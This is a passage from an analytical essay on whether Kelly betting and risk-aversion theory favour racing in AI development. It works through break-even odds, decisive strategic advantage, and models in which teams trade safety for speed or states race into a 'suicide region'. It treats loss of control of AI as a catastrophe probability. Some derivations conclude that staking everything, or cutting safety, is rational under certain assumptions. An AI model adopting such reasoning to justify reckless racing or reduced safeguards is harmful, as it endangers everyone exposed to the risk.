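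Demski also thought the median was a poor guide to risk in general, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. In a single race, as in a single coin toss, maximising the median means gambling whenever the odds of winning are better than even. Samuelson made a similar objection in 1963 to always choosing the option more likely to leave a person better off. Anyone following that rule would have to accept a 51% chance of winning $1 million against a 49% chance of losing the same sum. The rule can also produce circular preferences, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

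Critics of Demski's post replied that expected money has a worse defect, because it can depend almost entirely on a lucky streak that will never happen. Demski had some sympathy with this. He called ignoring very improbable extremes a "hack", but an interesting one, and regretted that nobody had found solid principles behind it.

The most direct response was *A non logarithmic argument for Kelly*, which derives Kelly's stake for a person who values every dollar equally. It compares the total winnings of two strategies across a sample of players. If the number of rounds goes to infinity before the sample grows, nearly every player's share of heads settles at one half and the Kelly strategy has the higher total. If the sample grows first, a few players with enormous winnings dominate the total, and staking everything does better. Staking everything also does better in any game with a fixed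 last round, so a person who values every dollar equally should still stake everything on a single favourable bet.

When there is only one race, Demski's argument is stronger than his critics'. Their best points apply only when there are many bets whose results multiply, a condition Wentworth himself insisted on. His example was high-frequency traders, who can't use twice as much money on the same opportunity and so have no reason to follow Kelly.

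### A half share or the whole prize

Suppose two rivals could agree to divide the world's future resources equally. One of them can instead race, with a probability *p* of getting everything. If it loses, it keeps a small fraction *k* of the total. It should race only if

p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(k) > u(0.5).

The chance of winning at which it is indifferent is therefore

p = [u(0.5) − u(k)] / [u(1) − u(k)].

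If the loser keeps 1%, the break-even chance is 0.49/0.99, or about 49%, for a party that values resources linearly. Under log utility, it is log 50 / log 100, or 85%. The table covers other cases. The numbers are illustrations, since nobody has measured a state's utility function or knows what a loser would keep.

| Loser keeps | Linear (γ = 0) | Square root (γ = 0.5) | Log (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
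| 10% | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| One millionth | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.999999 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.71 | no chance below 1 | no chance below 1 |

A party with an 80% chance of winning should race rather than settle for half if it has square-root utility, whatever the loser keeps. With log utility, it should race if the loser keeps 10% but settle if the loser keeps 1%. The choice depends on the shape of the utility function and the outcome of losing, and neither depends on how many races there will be. The winner might, however, be able to take the loser's 10%.

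The last two rows show the difference between great caution and an absolute ban on racing. Under log utility, a side that would keep a millionth of the world's resources if it lost still has a reason to race at odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. If it would keep nothing, no odds are good enough. Few governments would care so much about the difference between these two defeats. Anyone who uses the bottom row to argue against racing is relying on log utility at the point where it violates continuity and is least believable.

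Buchak's theory raises every threshold that is below 1. With the weights from Samuelson's bet, *p*² replaces *p* in the calculation, so the break-even chance becomes the square root of the figure in the table. If the loser keeps 1%, even a party that values resources linearly would then need a 70% chance of winning instead of 49%.

The table also assumes that the half share is certain. Suppose instead that the agreement holds with probability *s*, and that a party whose rival breaks it ends up as badly off as if it had lost the race. As long as the loser keeps something, the break-even chance of winning is *s* times the figure in the table. If the rival has a 50% chance of cheating, a party with log utility should race when its chance of winning exceeds about 42%, and a party with γ = 2 should race when it exceeds 49%. Risk aversion favours the safer option, but an agreement that fails half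 the time is hardly safer than a race at even odds. If the loser keeps nothing, both options have an expected log utility of minus infinity, so it can't be used to rank them.

The danger of losing control of AI is a reason not to race. The 15% risk of catastrophe in the model by Roussel and colleagues limits the chance of a safe victory to 85%, even for a state certain to beat its rival. If a loser keeps 1%, that is about the chance of winning at which a state with log utility would value racing and a guaranteed half equally. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be worse than keeping 1%, so on these numbers a state with log utility and a reliable offer of half should refuse to race.

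### When abundance weakens the reason to gamble

Eric Drexler considers this kind of choice when he argues that abundance gives rivals less reason to fight. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he compares the thousandfold increase in resources with a 50% increase. With the 50% increase, a rival that took 90% of the new total instead of half would more than double its gain in log utility. With the thousandfold increase, taking 90% instead of half would add only about 9% to an already very large gain.

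Drexler said in a 2018 talk that "greed brings risk". How much of that risk a rival should accept depends on the size of the total resources. If failure would leave a rival with only the resources it has now, and it has log utility, then after a 50% increase in the total it should try for 90% rather than half of the total unless the chance of failure is above 59%. After a thousandfold increase, it should settle for half if the chance of failure is above 8%.

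A gamble for the whole total follows the same pattern. The 91% threshold for a rival with log utility assumes that a loser goes back to its present resources. It falls to 77% if the total grows only tenfold and to 37% if it grows by half. Drexler is right that abundance makes the gamble less attractive in this case, because the loser misses out on more as the total grows.

But log utility depends only on ratios. If the loser always keeps 1% of the total, growth makes everyone richer but the break-even chance stays at 85%. Drexler's conclusion therefore depends on the loser's wealth growing more slowly than the total, or on a utility function that flattens faster than log utility at great wealth. He mentions the second possibility, noting that people can satisfy some desires completely.

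It also depends on rivals being fairly cautious. However much the total grows, the break-even chance never exceeds 50% for a rival with linear utility or 71% for one with square-root utility. A government with either utility that put its chance of winning at 80% would risk a thousandfold improvement in its position to try for twice as much.

Drexler doubts log utility at this scale. In a footnote, he compares someone on $100,000 a year who could double it with someone who is about to receive either $100 million or $200 million a year. Log utility makes the two doublings equally valuable, but he thinks most people would care far more about the first. The same doubt applies to defeat. If total wealth grew a thousandfold, a rival whose share fell from half to 1% would still be 20 times richer than it is today, yet log utility treats that fall as just as bad as it would be without any growth.

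If only material comfort mattered, such a defeat might be easy to bear, and the reason for caution would be weaker than the table suggests. But a state that lost its independence along with its share might think 20 times its present wealth poor compensation. Drexler hopes to remove the fear of losing independence by making states secure against richer neighbours. He believes strong defences could do this even when resources are very unequal, but the loser of a decisive race has, by definition, no such defence.

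## Whether the AI race is one bet or part of a series

Kelly's reasons for holding money back all concern later bets, and the loser of a decisive race has no later bets to make. But AI developers have competed for years, and so far the losers have been able to try again. The growth argument could still apply if the decisive race belongs to a longer series.

### The case for a final contest

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* argues that the case for racing relies on several hidden premises, the first of which is that AI could give a superpower such an advantage.

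Leopold Aschenbrenner defended the premise in 2024, writing that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. His reason was an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI. If the leader is six months ahead when its systems make research ten times faster, then by the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken five years at the old pace.

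The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, describes the winner's monopoly as nearly endless and fatal for the loser. It concludes that Washington and Beijing are in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid that the other will get it first.

Faster research alone doesn't make a lead permanent, because the rival's research speeds up too, six months later. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the United States could beat China to AGI by a year or two at most, and asks what good that would do if the Americans then "stand by while they catch up". The winner would have to use its lead to stop the loser, by force or the threat of it, to make the contest final. Whether a race is final therefore depends partly on what the winner is willing to do.

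### The case for a series

Recent competition among AI companies looks like a series. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks models by their combined score on a set of tests. In 2026 Anthropic led the ranking with Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* already predicted that an OpenAI model would pull ahead in coding. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google was back among the top three developers after more than seven months without a new model in Argon's class. Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and up from 30 for Google's previous model in that class. Four weeks later, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google had taken first place. By 18 November three models ranked above Carbon, according to *Google continues to accelerate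 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026): OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's own Neon.

The leader isn't always ahead at everything, either. On the day Carbon took first place overall, Artificial Analysis's test of office work ranked it below several models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Google therefore lagged for months without being shut out. But the index measures how well models do on tests, which is very different from a state's ability to disarm a rival. The record shows that past rounds were not decisive, but every round observed so far was by definition not the last, so the record can't rule out that a later one will be decisive.

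Older technologies also suggest that a race need not be decisive. Scott Alexander, whose betting argument treats AI as a stake of 100%, argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that racing makes little sense if AI is only as important as electricity or cars. Edison got rich from electricity, but it did not change the balance of power, and every developed country now has it. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from a new invention. Factories took decades to gain much from electric power because their owners had to redesign them around it.

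Slow adoption would give a loser time to copy the winner and rebuild. But slow adoption is better evidence about economies than about war, because a military that needed only a few systems to disable an opponent's defences would not have to wait for hospitals and factories to reorganise.

### How the two contests meet Kelly's conditions

Competition over model releases is fairly close to the repeated betting that Kelly had in mind, while a contest for lasting dominance is not.

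| | Competing model releases | Contest for lasting dominance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition | A new round every few weeks or months | One round |
| Reinvestment | Revenue and know-how from one model help pay for the next | Only the winner has much to reinvest |
| Independence | Low, since each model builds on the last | Low, since rivals use similar methods |
| Known odds | Rough estimates from past releases | No past cases |
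| Something left to play for | Yes, for any developer that stays solvent | Little for the loser, and nothing for anyone after extinction |

The lack of independence is the least serious of these problems for the theory, since Algoet and Cover's result doesn't assume independence. It matters more for safety, because a flaw that causes one developer to lose control of its AI could well be present in its rivals' systems too.

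The lack of known odds is harder to deal with, because nobody can run the race many times to choose between Aaronson's 2% and the 15% in Roussel and colleagues' model.

A company that follows Kelly's rule across its model releases may therefore be acting sensibly, even if the rule is no use in the decisive round. But perhaps nobody will know which round is decisive until it is over.

### A series that could end at any round

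Suppose developers compete in rounds, one for each generation of models, and each round has a 20% chance of ending the race. The race would then last five rounds on average, with an 11% chance (0.8^10) of continuing past ten.

Theorems about infinitely long series give little guidance here. On the 60% coin, Breiman's guarantee is useless to a gambler who plays fewer than about nine rounds, and if each round has a 20% chance of being the last, 87% of series end by the ninth round. Surviving longer doesn't increase the expected number of rounds left, which is five at the start of every round.

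If a bettor knows the number of rounds, she can use *backward induction*. She works out the best stake in the last round for every sum she might have by then, uses those results to choose her stake in the round before, and continues back to the present.

For example, suppose a woman needs $200 and has no use for any smaller sum. She can bet on the 60% coin in $50 chips. With one round left, she has a 60% chance of success if she holds $100 or $150 and no chance if she holds $50. With two rounds left and $150, she should stake $50. She succeeds at once 60% of the time, and after a loss she still has $100 and one more try, so her chance is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. The other figures follow in the same way:

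| Rounds left | Chance from $50 | Chance from $100 | Chance from $150 | Best stake from $100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 60% | $100 |
| 2 | 36% | 60% | 84% | $100 |
| 3 | 36% | 64.8% | 84% | $50 |

With three rounds left, she does better by staking half, because she has enough time to recover from a loss.

If a race ends at random, she has no known last round to work backward from. Her position is the same whenever she starts a round with $100, though, so she can compare two plans directly. Staking everything gives her a 60% chance of success. Staking $50 at a time gives her a 42% chance if each round has a 20% chance of being the last, and a 65% chance if that figure is 2%. She should stake everything when the chance that a round is the last is above about 5%.

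A government that mainly wants security but does not yet have it is in a similar position. The more likely it thinks the next round is to be the last, the more reason it has to stake everything. Samuelson's proof implies that a government with constant relative risk aversion has no such reason. Neither conclusion comes from a limit theorem.

Kelly's rule can be a poor guide even in a fairly long game. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* argues that Kelly betting and maximizing expected winnings each suit a different class of problem. Readers discussing the post brought up the 60% coin experiment, which capped winnings at $250. With 300 flips left, backward induction gives a first bet of about $2, compared with $5 under Kelly's rule. A player who uses backward induction throughout ends with $246.61 on average, while a Kelly bettor averages $238.04.

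Nobody knows the chance that a given round of AI development will be final. If it had been a steady 20%, ten rounds without a decisive winner would have been fairly unlikely, so the many changes of lead are some evidence that the chance was lower than that in the past. They are much weaker evidence about the future if the chance rises as AI takes over more of the research. A race could also end because the rivals no longer want to run it. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026, draft) finds that if racing makes the rivals richer, they eventually become rich enough that they stop.

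### The race among civilization's other bets

Alexander counted AI as one of many technologies on which humanity has bet, which would restore the long run that Kelly betting relies on. The bets in a Kelly series don't have to be alike, so a single series could include steam engines, vaccines and nuclear power.

This is a good reason to add up risks across technologies. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) describe a model by the economist Chad Jones in which technological development is like Russian roulette, with each experiment carrying some risk of catastrophe. If the risk is 2% each time, humanity's chance of survival falls below half at the 35th experiment. Someone willing to accept Aaronson's 2% once would need to limit how often they accept it.

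But a long series of bets makes the overall result predictable only if no single bet dominates. Suppose a thousand inventions each raise or lower the world's wealth by about 1%, with equal probability, and AI either multiplies it by 1,000 or divides it by 1,000. The thousand ordinary inventions together would typically change the total by a factor of about 1.4, which is far too little to make up for a loss from AI. If AI caused extinction, there would be no later inventions to offset the loss.

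Adding AI to the list therefore gives people a reason to limit the total risk they take. It doesn't determine how much of that total should come from AI, which may offer more than all the other inventions combined.

### A policy of accepting such bets

A second approach is to judge the policy of taking gambles like this one, whether or not another will come along. The best-known example is from *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until it collapsed later that year. Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

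Bankman-Fried's only firm condition was that the second Earth be in a separate universe, since people might otherwise have colonised it anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to "nonexistence", and Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Both of them were right about the arithmetic. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is only about 1 in 840. All the expected value comes from the one outcome in which every bet wins and there are 1,024 Earths.

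How bad the policy is depends on how many offers arrive. The table assumes that a player accepts every offer, and that after each success there is a fixed chance of receiving another:

| Chance of another offer | Chance that anything survives | Expected number of Earths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 51% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 34% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 17% | 1.11 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.65 |
| 99% | 1% | infinite |

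The last row is a version of the St Petersburg paradox, which Cowen mentioned, in which a game has infinite expected value but hardly anyone would pay much to play it. The first row is the single bet. If only one offer will ever come, accepting it has the same result as following a policy of accepting all such offers, so the policy gives no extra reason to refuse. Most people would still refuse because of the 49% chance of losing everything.

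If more offers will come, it helps to consider the whole policy. A player can accept one offer and then stop, or decide in advance how much total risk to take. Some forum contributors have concluded that the best policy is not always a sequence of best acts, since a person who always prefers one more round will play until she loses everything. Others replied that the two differ only when the game can go on forever, because with a fixed last round her best acts also make up her best policy.

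In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin argues that Bankman-Fried was making errors, not just expressing an unusual taste for risk. Like SimonM, she says that Kelly's rule comes from repeated betting and doesn't need log utility, at least for anyone willing to ignore extremely unlikely events. She attributes the high expected value of betting everything to histories with zero probability, but a commenter pointed out that such histories add nothing to an expected value. The history in which every bet wins has a positive probability after any finite number of rounds, and its winnings grow faster than its probability shrinks.

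Her argument also does not apply to a single bet. One of Bankman-Fried's examples was a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake, which he said to assume would be available only once. Under Kelly's rule, someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000, but he said he would stake more like $50,000. A 10% chance is not vanishingly small, and Constantin distinguishes accepting a particular low chance of success from accepting ever lower chances without limit. Her better objection to the larger stake is that charities do less good with their second billion than with their first, which is a claim about utility.

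Abram Demski's *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility* also attributes the problem to the utility function. If two Earths are worth only √2 times as much as one, a single round of Cowen's game is worth 0.51 × √2 = 0.72 of an Earth, and a player should refuse even the first offer. This valuation also has a drawback, since the people on a second Earth count for less because the first one exists.

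### Ruin as an absorbing state

In online debates about *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, some writers trace the problem to extinction being an *absorbing state*, an outcome after which no further bets are possible. They argue that expected value hides what happens when people keep risking it. One of them simulated 500 worlds in which each press of a button had a 90% chance of doubling all happiness and a 10% chance of ending it. The last world ended after 59 presses. He proposed using expected value for single bets and for repeated bets whose payoffs add, and the ergodicity argument for repeated bets whose payoffs multiply. He conceded that the single case "remains a challenge", so his proposal does not settle how to treat a single decisive race.

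Critics objected that the line between single and repeated bets is not sharp. Two tosses of Peters's coin are equivalent to one bet with a 25% chance of multiplying wealth by 2.25, a 50% chance of multiplying it by 0.9 and a 25% chance of multiplying it by 0.36. If one theory applies to the two tosses and another to the single bet, the same prospect could get two different answers.

Absorbing states are also more common than the argument suggests. A gambler who brings a fixed sum to a casino can't continue once it is gone, but we can still analyse her bets. Another critic described a bet with a 99% chance of multiplying a person's money by 1,000 and a 1% chance of losing all of it. Someone might reasonably take this bet once or twice and then stop.

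According to the same forum post, extinction should count as an infinite loss because it destroys all the value of the future. A critic replied that this doesn't follow mathematically. If humanity faces a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year from other causes, its expected future is about 1,000 years, and the expected value of that future is finite as long as each year's value stays roughly constant. Even if humanity expanded into space at the speed of light, value would grow only with the cube of time, too slowly to produce an infinite total. The loss could still be enormous, but a small enough chance of it would be worth accepting for a large enough gain.

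### The growth that follows survival

The third way to restore the long run is to count the opportunities a civilization would have after surviving the race, since ruin would destroy those too.

Whether this favours caution depends on how the later opportunities relate to present wealth. If they multiply whatever a survivor has, they scale the results of winning and abstaining by the same factor, which drops out of the comparison under constant relative risk aversion. But suppose a woman with $100 can bet it all at even money on the 60% coin, and will receive a fixed $500 next week if she is still solvent. Betting gives her a 60% chance of $700, worth $420 on average, while refusing gives her $600 for certain, so even a risk-neutral person should refuse.

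Much of humanity's future may resemble the $500, because people could enjoy it whether or not anyone races. If racing carries a 15% risk of extinction, a risk-neutral planner should accept it only if success would make the whole future at least 18% better (1/0.85 = 1.18). This is a strong argument for caution that applies even to a single race, but it is based on the size of the loss and doesn't support Kelly's particular stake.

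The calculation is different for a state that expects the race to determine its growth rate. In the earlier example, the winner grows by 5% a year and the loser by 1%. Suppose a state that stays out grows by 3%, and all start with equal resources. A state that cares only about its resources at the end of the period should enter if its chance of winning is above the figure in the table.

| Relative risk aversion | After 10 years | After 100 years |
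| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0 (risk-neutral) | 46% | 13% |
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 50% | 50% |
| γ = 2 | 55% | 88% |

A longer future makes the bold state more willing to take risks and the cautious state less willing. The best choice is the same at both dates only under log utility, so later growth does not give everyone a reason to follow Kelly's rule.

### The risk of standing still

A gambler who refuses a bet keeps her money. A civilization that refuses a new technology may still face nuclear war and engineered diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the second of whom is the same Leopold Aschenbrenner who expects laggards to be left behind for good, analyse how such risks accumulate. In their first model, the *hazard rate* δ, which is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the level of technology. The chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is

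S = e^(−total hazard),

where the total hazard is the sum of δ over all future time. If technology stops advancing, δ stays above zero for ever, the total grows without limit, and S falls to zero. A hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

Faster progress reduces the total risk if it gets humanity through a dangerous period sooner. If the risk is 0.2% a year, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving a period that lasts 100 years and a 90% chance if it lasts 50. Faster progress helps in this way only if later technology eventually makes the world safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that could happen because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and then fall.

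Their argument corrects the gambling analogy's mistaken assumption that holding back is free of risk. It can even make a single large gamble look worthwhile. A one-off 15% risk of catastrophe equals the cumulative risk of about 163 years at 0.1% a year, so someone who cares about the next thousand years might accept it if success would end all later risk, but someone who cares mainly about the next hundred should not. However, humanity could also develop the same technology more slowly and with less risk.

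The result also supports an AI race less than it first appears to, because it covers risks that come from being at a certain level of technology, while much of the danger in a race comes from building the new system. If each such experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but avoiding the most dangerous ones lowers it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume in their first model that everything affecting the risk speeds up together. They show how much this matters with an example in which dangerous technology advances while safety measures improve on their own fixed schedule. If the technology grows with the square root of time, humanity has about a 14% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If it grows with time to the power of 1.5, the chance is zero. A race that speeds up AI but not the means of controlling it is closer to this example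 than to the balanced progress in their main result.

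## Whether a party can stake only part of what it has

Developing AI more slowly, or with fewer resources, seems equivalent to making a smaller bet. Half Kelly bettors, like those in Ziemba's simulation, are safer than full Kelly bettors because they keep the money they did not bet. A party in a decisive race gets the same protection only if it can stake part of what it has and would still have the rest after losing.

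### Spending and exposure

Dividing the stake is the easier part. A company can buy more or fewer chips, and a government can fund one laboratory or ten. It is harder to know what a loser would keep of its unspent resources, which is its *retention*. Suppose a party spends a fraction *f* of everything it has on the race and loses, and the winner leaves it a fraction ρ of the remainder. It then has ρ(1 − f), so it has lost

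1 − ρ(1 − f).

A company that spends 60% of its money on a failed product and keeps the rest (ρ = 1) loses 60%. A state that spends 2% of its resources on AI and keeps only a tenth of the remainder after a defeat loses 90.2%. It would have lost 90.4% if it had spent twice as much, and 90% if it had spent nothing and still been defeated. Halving its AI budget would have reduced the loss by only 0.1% of its resources, so the amount it loses in a defeat barely depends on how much it spends.

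A casino cannot take money that a player has not bet, and the law gives similar protection to a company that loses a race for customers. The company still owns its cash and buildings, and its shareholders are not liable for its debts. A state that lost to a dominant rival would have no court to appeal to. To keep what it had, it would have to rely on allies, on defences that still worked, or on the winner's restraint. A nuclear arsenal that remained a credible threat would help it keep more than spending less on data centres would, although a race whose loser could still deter the winner would not be fully decisive.

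### A model of how much to spend

A small model with invented numbers shows how much retention matters. A party has a budget of 1 and spends *f* of it against a rival that spends 0.5. It wins with probability f/(f + 0.5). Victory brings a gain of 10 on top of whatever the party kept, for a total of 11 − f. If retention is complete, defeat leaves it with 1 − f. With log utility, it should choose the *f* that maximizes

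f/(f + 0.5) × log(11 − f) + 0.5/(f + 0.5) × log(1 − f).

Unlike Kelly's gambler, this party improves its odds by staking more. Even so, the best *f* is only about 0.65, which gives it a 56% chance of winning. Beyond that point, the higher chance of winning isn't worth giving up more of the savings it would live on after a defeat.

Now suppose the winner leaves the loser with 0.01, however much the loser saved. Savings are then useful only to a party that wins, and a winner hardly needs them. Raising *f* from 0.65 to 1 reduces the winner's total from 10.35 to 10, but it increases the chance of winning to 67%. The best *f* is now 1. The same change affects parties with other attitudes to risk:

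| Relative risk aversion | Best *f* if the loser keeps its savings | Best *f* if the loser keeps 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0 (risk-neutral) | 1 | 1 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 1 |
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 0.65 | 1 |
| γ = 2 | 0.22 | 1 |

When the loser forfeits its savings, even the most cautious party in the table should race all-out, because it is more averse to defeat than the others and only spending makes defeat less likely in the model. A state with log utility may therefore do best to stake everything, although a gambler with the same utility never should.

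The results fall in between if the loser keeps the 0.01 plus only a fraction of its savings. A party with log utility should spend about 0.72 if that fraction is 50% and about 0.87 if it is 10%. If the fraction is below about 4%, the party should save nothing.

The model leaves out the rival's response and the risk of an accident. If one party staked 1 and the rival matched it, each would have an even chance, just as if both had staked 0.5, but neither would have any savings left. Racing would also be less attractive if hurrying made accidents more likely.

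### Safety as the stake

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety rather than by spending money. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity".

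Enmity has much the same effect here as low retention has in the spending model. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and when *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. The loser gets 1 − *e* however careful it was, just as the loser in the spending model got 0.01 however much it saved.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. These effects balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

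s = µ/(en),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster in every row of the table. With five teams that know nobody's capability, the chance falls from 80% to 60%. Unlike a gambler, who does better by knowing the odds, the teams are safest when all of them are ignorant, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

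Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but can reduce enmity. They suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. These all make losing less bad, so a team has less to fear from being careful.

### Why a shared disaster may not deter anyone

Making the disaster worse might seem to be another way to encourage caution. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that it can have no effect at all. Two risk-neutral states compete to deploy an AI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise both states suffer a loss of *D*. If it is safe, the state that deployed second still gets a share *S* of the value. The two payoffs are

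leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large *D* is. But deploying the AI has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Suppose the AI costs 1, has an 80% chance of being safe and would cause a loss of 100 if it were unsafe. If the follower gets nothing, the states race for any prize above 1.25, although deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 26.25. Between those values, each state races even though its expected result is a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and the Lowy Institute's commentary applies the phrase to Washington and Beijing.

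The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AI if this state waits. In that case, a state that holds back alone saves only its cost of 1. If both held back, each would also avoid an expected loss of 20. Restraint is therefore worth far more when it is mutual, whereas a gambler benefits from betting less regardless of what other gamblers do.

A large *D* can even encourage racing. If a state thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75, winning reduces its expected loss from disaster by 0.05 × 100 = 5. That exceeds the cost of 1, so the state would race even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this reduction a "saviour premium", and it is largest for the states most worried about disaster. If both states believe their own AI would be safer, at least one is wrong.

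### When boldness is right

So far the case for staking everything has depended on the loser forfeiting its reserve. A party that needs to reach some threshold may have reason to stake everything even if its reserve is safe. Breiman credits the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with working out how best to pursue a fixed target in an unfavourable game. Their strategy, *bold play*, is to stake everything on each bet, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

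Suppose a gambler has 25 units and needs 100. He can bet at even money for as long as he likes. If he plays boldly, he has to win twice in a row, betting 25 and then 50. In the alternatives below, he bets the same small amount each time until he reaches 100 or goes broke.

| Stake | 40% chance of winning each bet | 50% | 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold play | 16% | 25% | 36% |
| 5 units at a time | 0.2% | 25% | 87% |
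| 1 unit at a time | about 1 in 16 trillion | 25% | 99.996% |

At 40%, every unit bet loses 0.2 units on average, so the gambler wants to bet as little as possible in total. The bold player bets 45 units on average (25, plus a 40% chance of another 50) and loses 9 of them. That leaves an average of 16, which means a 16% chance of ending with 100 rather than nothing. The player who bets one unit at a time bets about 125 on average and so loses essentially all 25 of his units. At 60%, the gambler has the edge and wants to bet as much as he can in total before he stops. Breiman remarked on how abruptly the best strategy changes when a game turns from unfavourable to favourable.

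Betting small also takes time. With a 60% chance of winning each bet, the one-unit player makes about 375 bets on average. If he were allowed only two bets, he would have to play boldly, and his chance of reaching the target would be 36%. With ten bets, his best possible chance would be 48%, by Breiman's formula.

A weak state that will lose its independence unless it overtakes a stronger rival may be in the position of the gambler at 40%. A series of modest programmes would wear it down, while one large effort would give it a chance. But the argument applies only if anything short of the target is nearly worthless. A gambler at 40% who would be content with his 25 units shouldn't bet at all, and neither should a state that is already secure.

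The forum post *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* describes a rescue in which staking everything seems humane. All 1,024 residents of a town have a fatal parasite, and a pharmacist will cure one of them, chosen at random, for each gold coin. The rescuer has one coin and can bet at even money with a 51% chance of winning. Using the coin at once gives each resident a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival, while betting everything ten times in a row raises that chance to 1 in 840.

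The example has a cap rather than a strict threshold, because each life up to the 1,024th counts equally. The odds are also favourable, so making many small bets helps if the pharmacist allows it. A commenter calculated that a rescuer who always bets one coin has about a 4% chance of saving the whole town. A successful rescue would take about 49,000 bets on average. If the pharmacist will play only ten rounds, no plan beats staking everything. If he sold a single treatment for the whole town, at 1,024 coins, the coin she held back would be worthless, like the savings of a defeated state.

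### Splitting the budget

Companies already divide their resources between racing and other things. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. Over 100 staff moved to safety work, according to Ana Maria Constantin's news report *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

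Anthropic was holding back labour and time from the race, but neither is a reserve in Kelly's sense. An engineer who spends December on security leaves the company no richer if a rival wins, but she does make an accident or a theft less likely. Her work therefore corresponds to a higher *s* in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is a good reason to do it even if nothing would survive a defeat.

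A company with other businesses has a reserve, such as advertising revenue or a warehouse network, that would survive a failed bet on AI. Property law protects that reserve very well in a commercial race, but its protection is doubtful in a decisive one. A state that spends 2% of its income on AI and the rest on schools, roads and soldiers has also split its budget, but of that other spending, only the money spent on soldiers might help it keep what it has if it lost the race.

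### A share in the winner's gains

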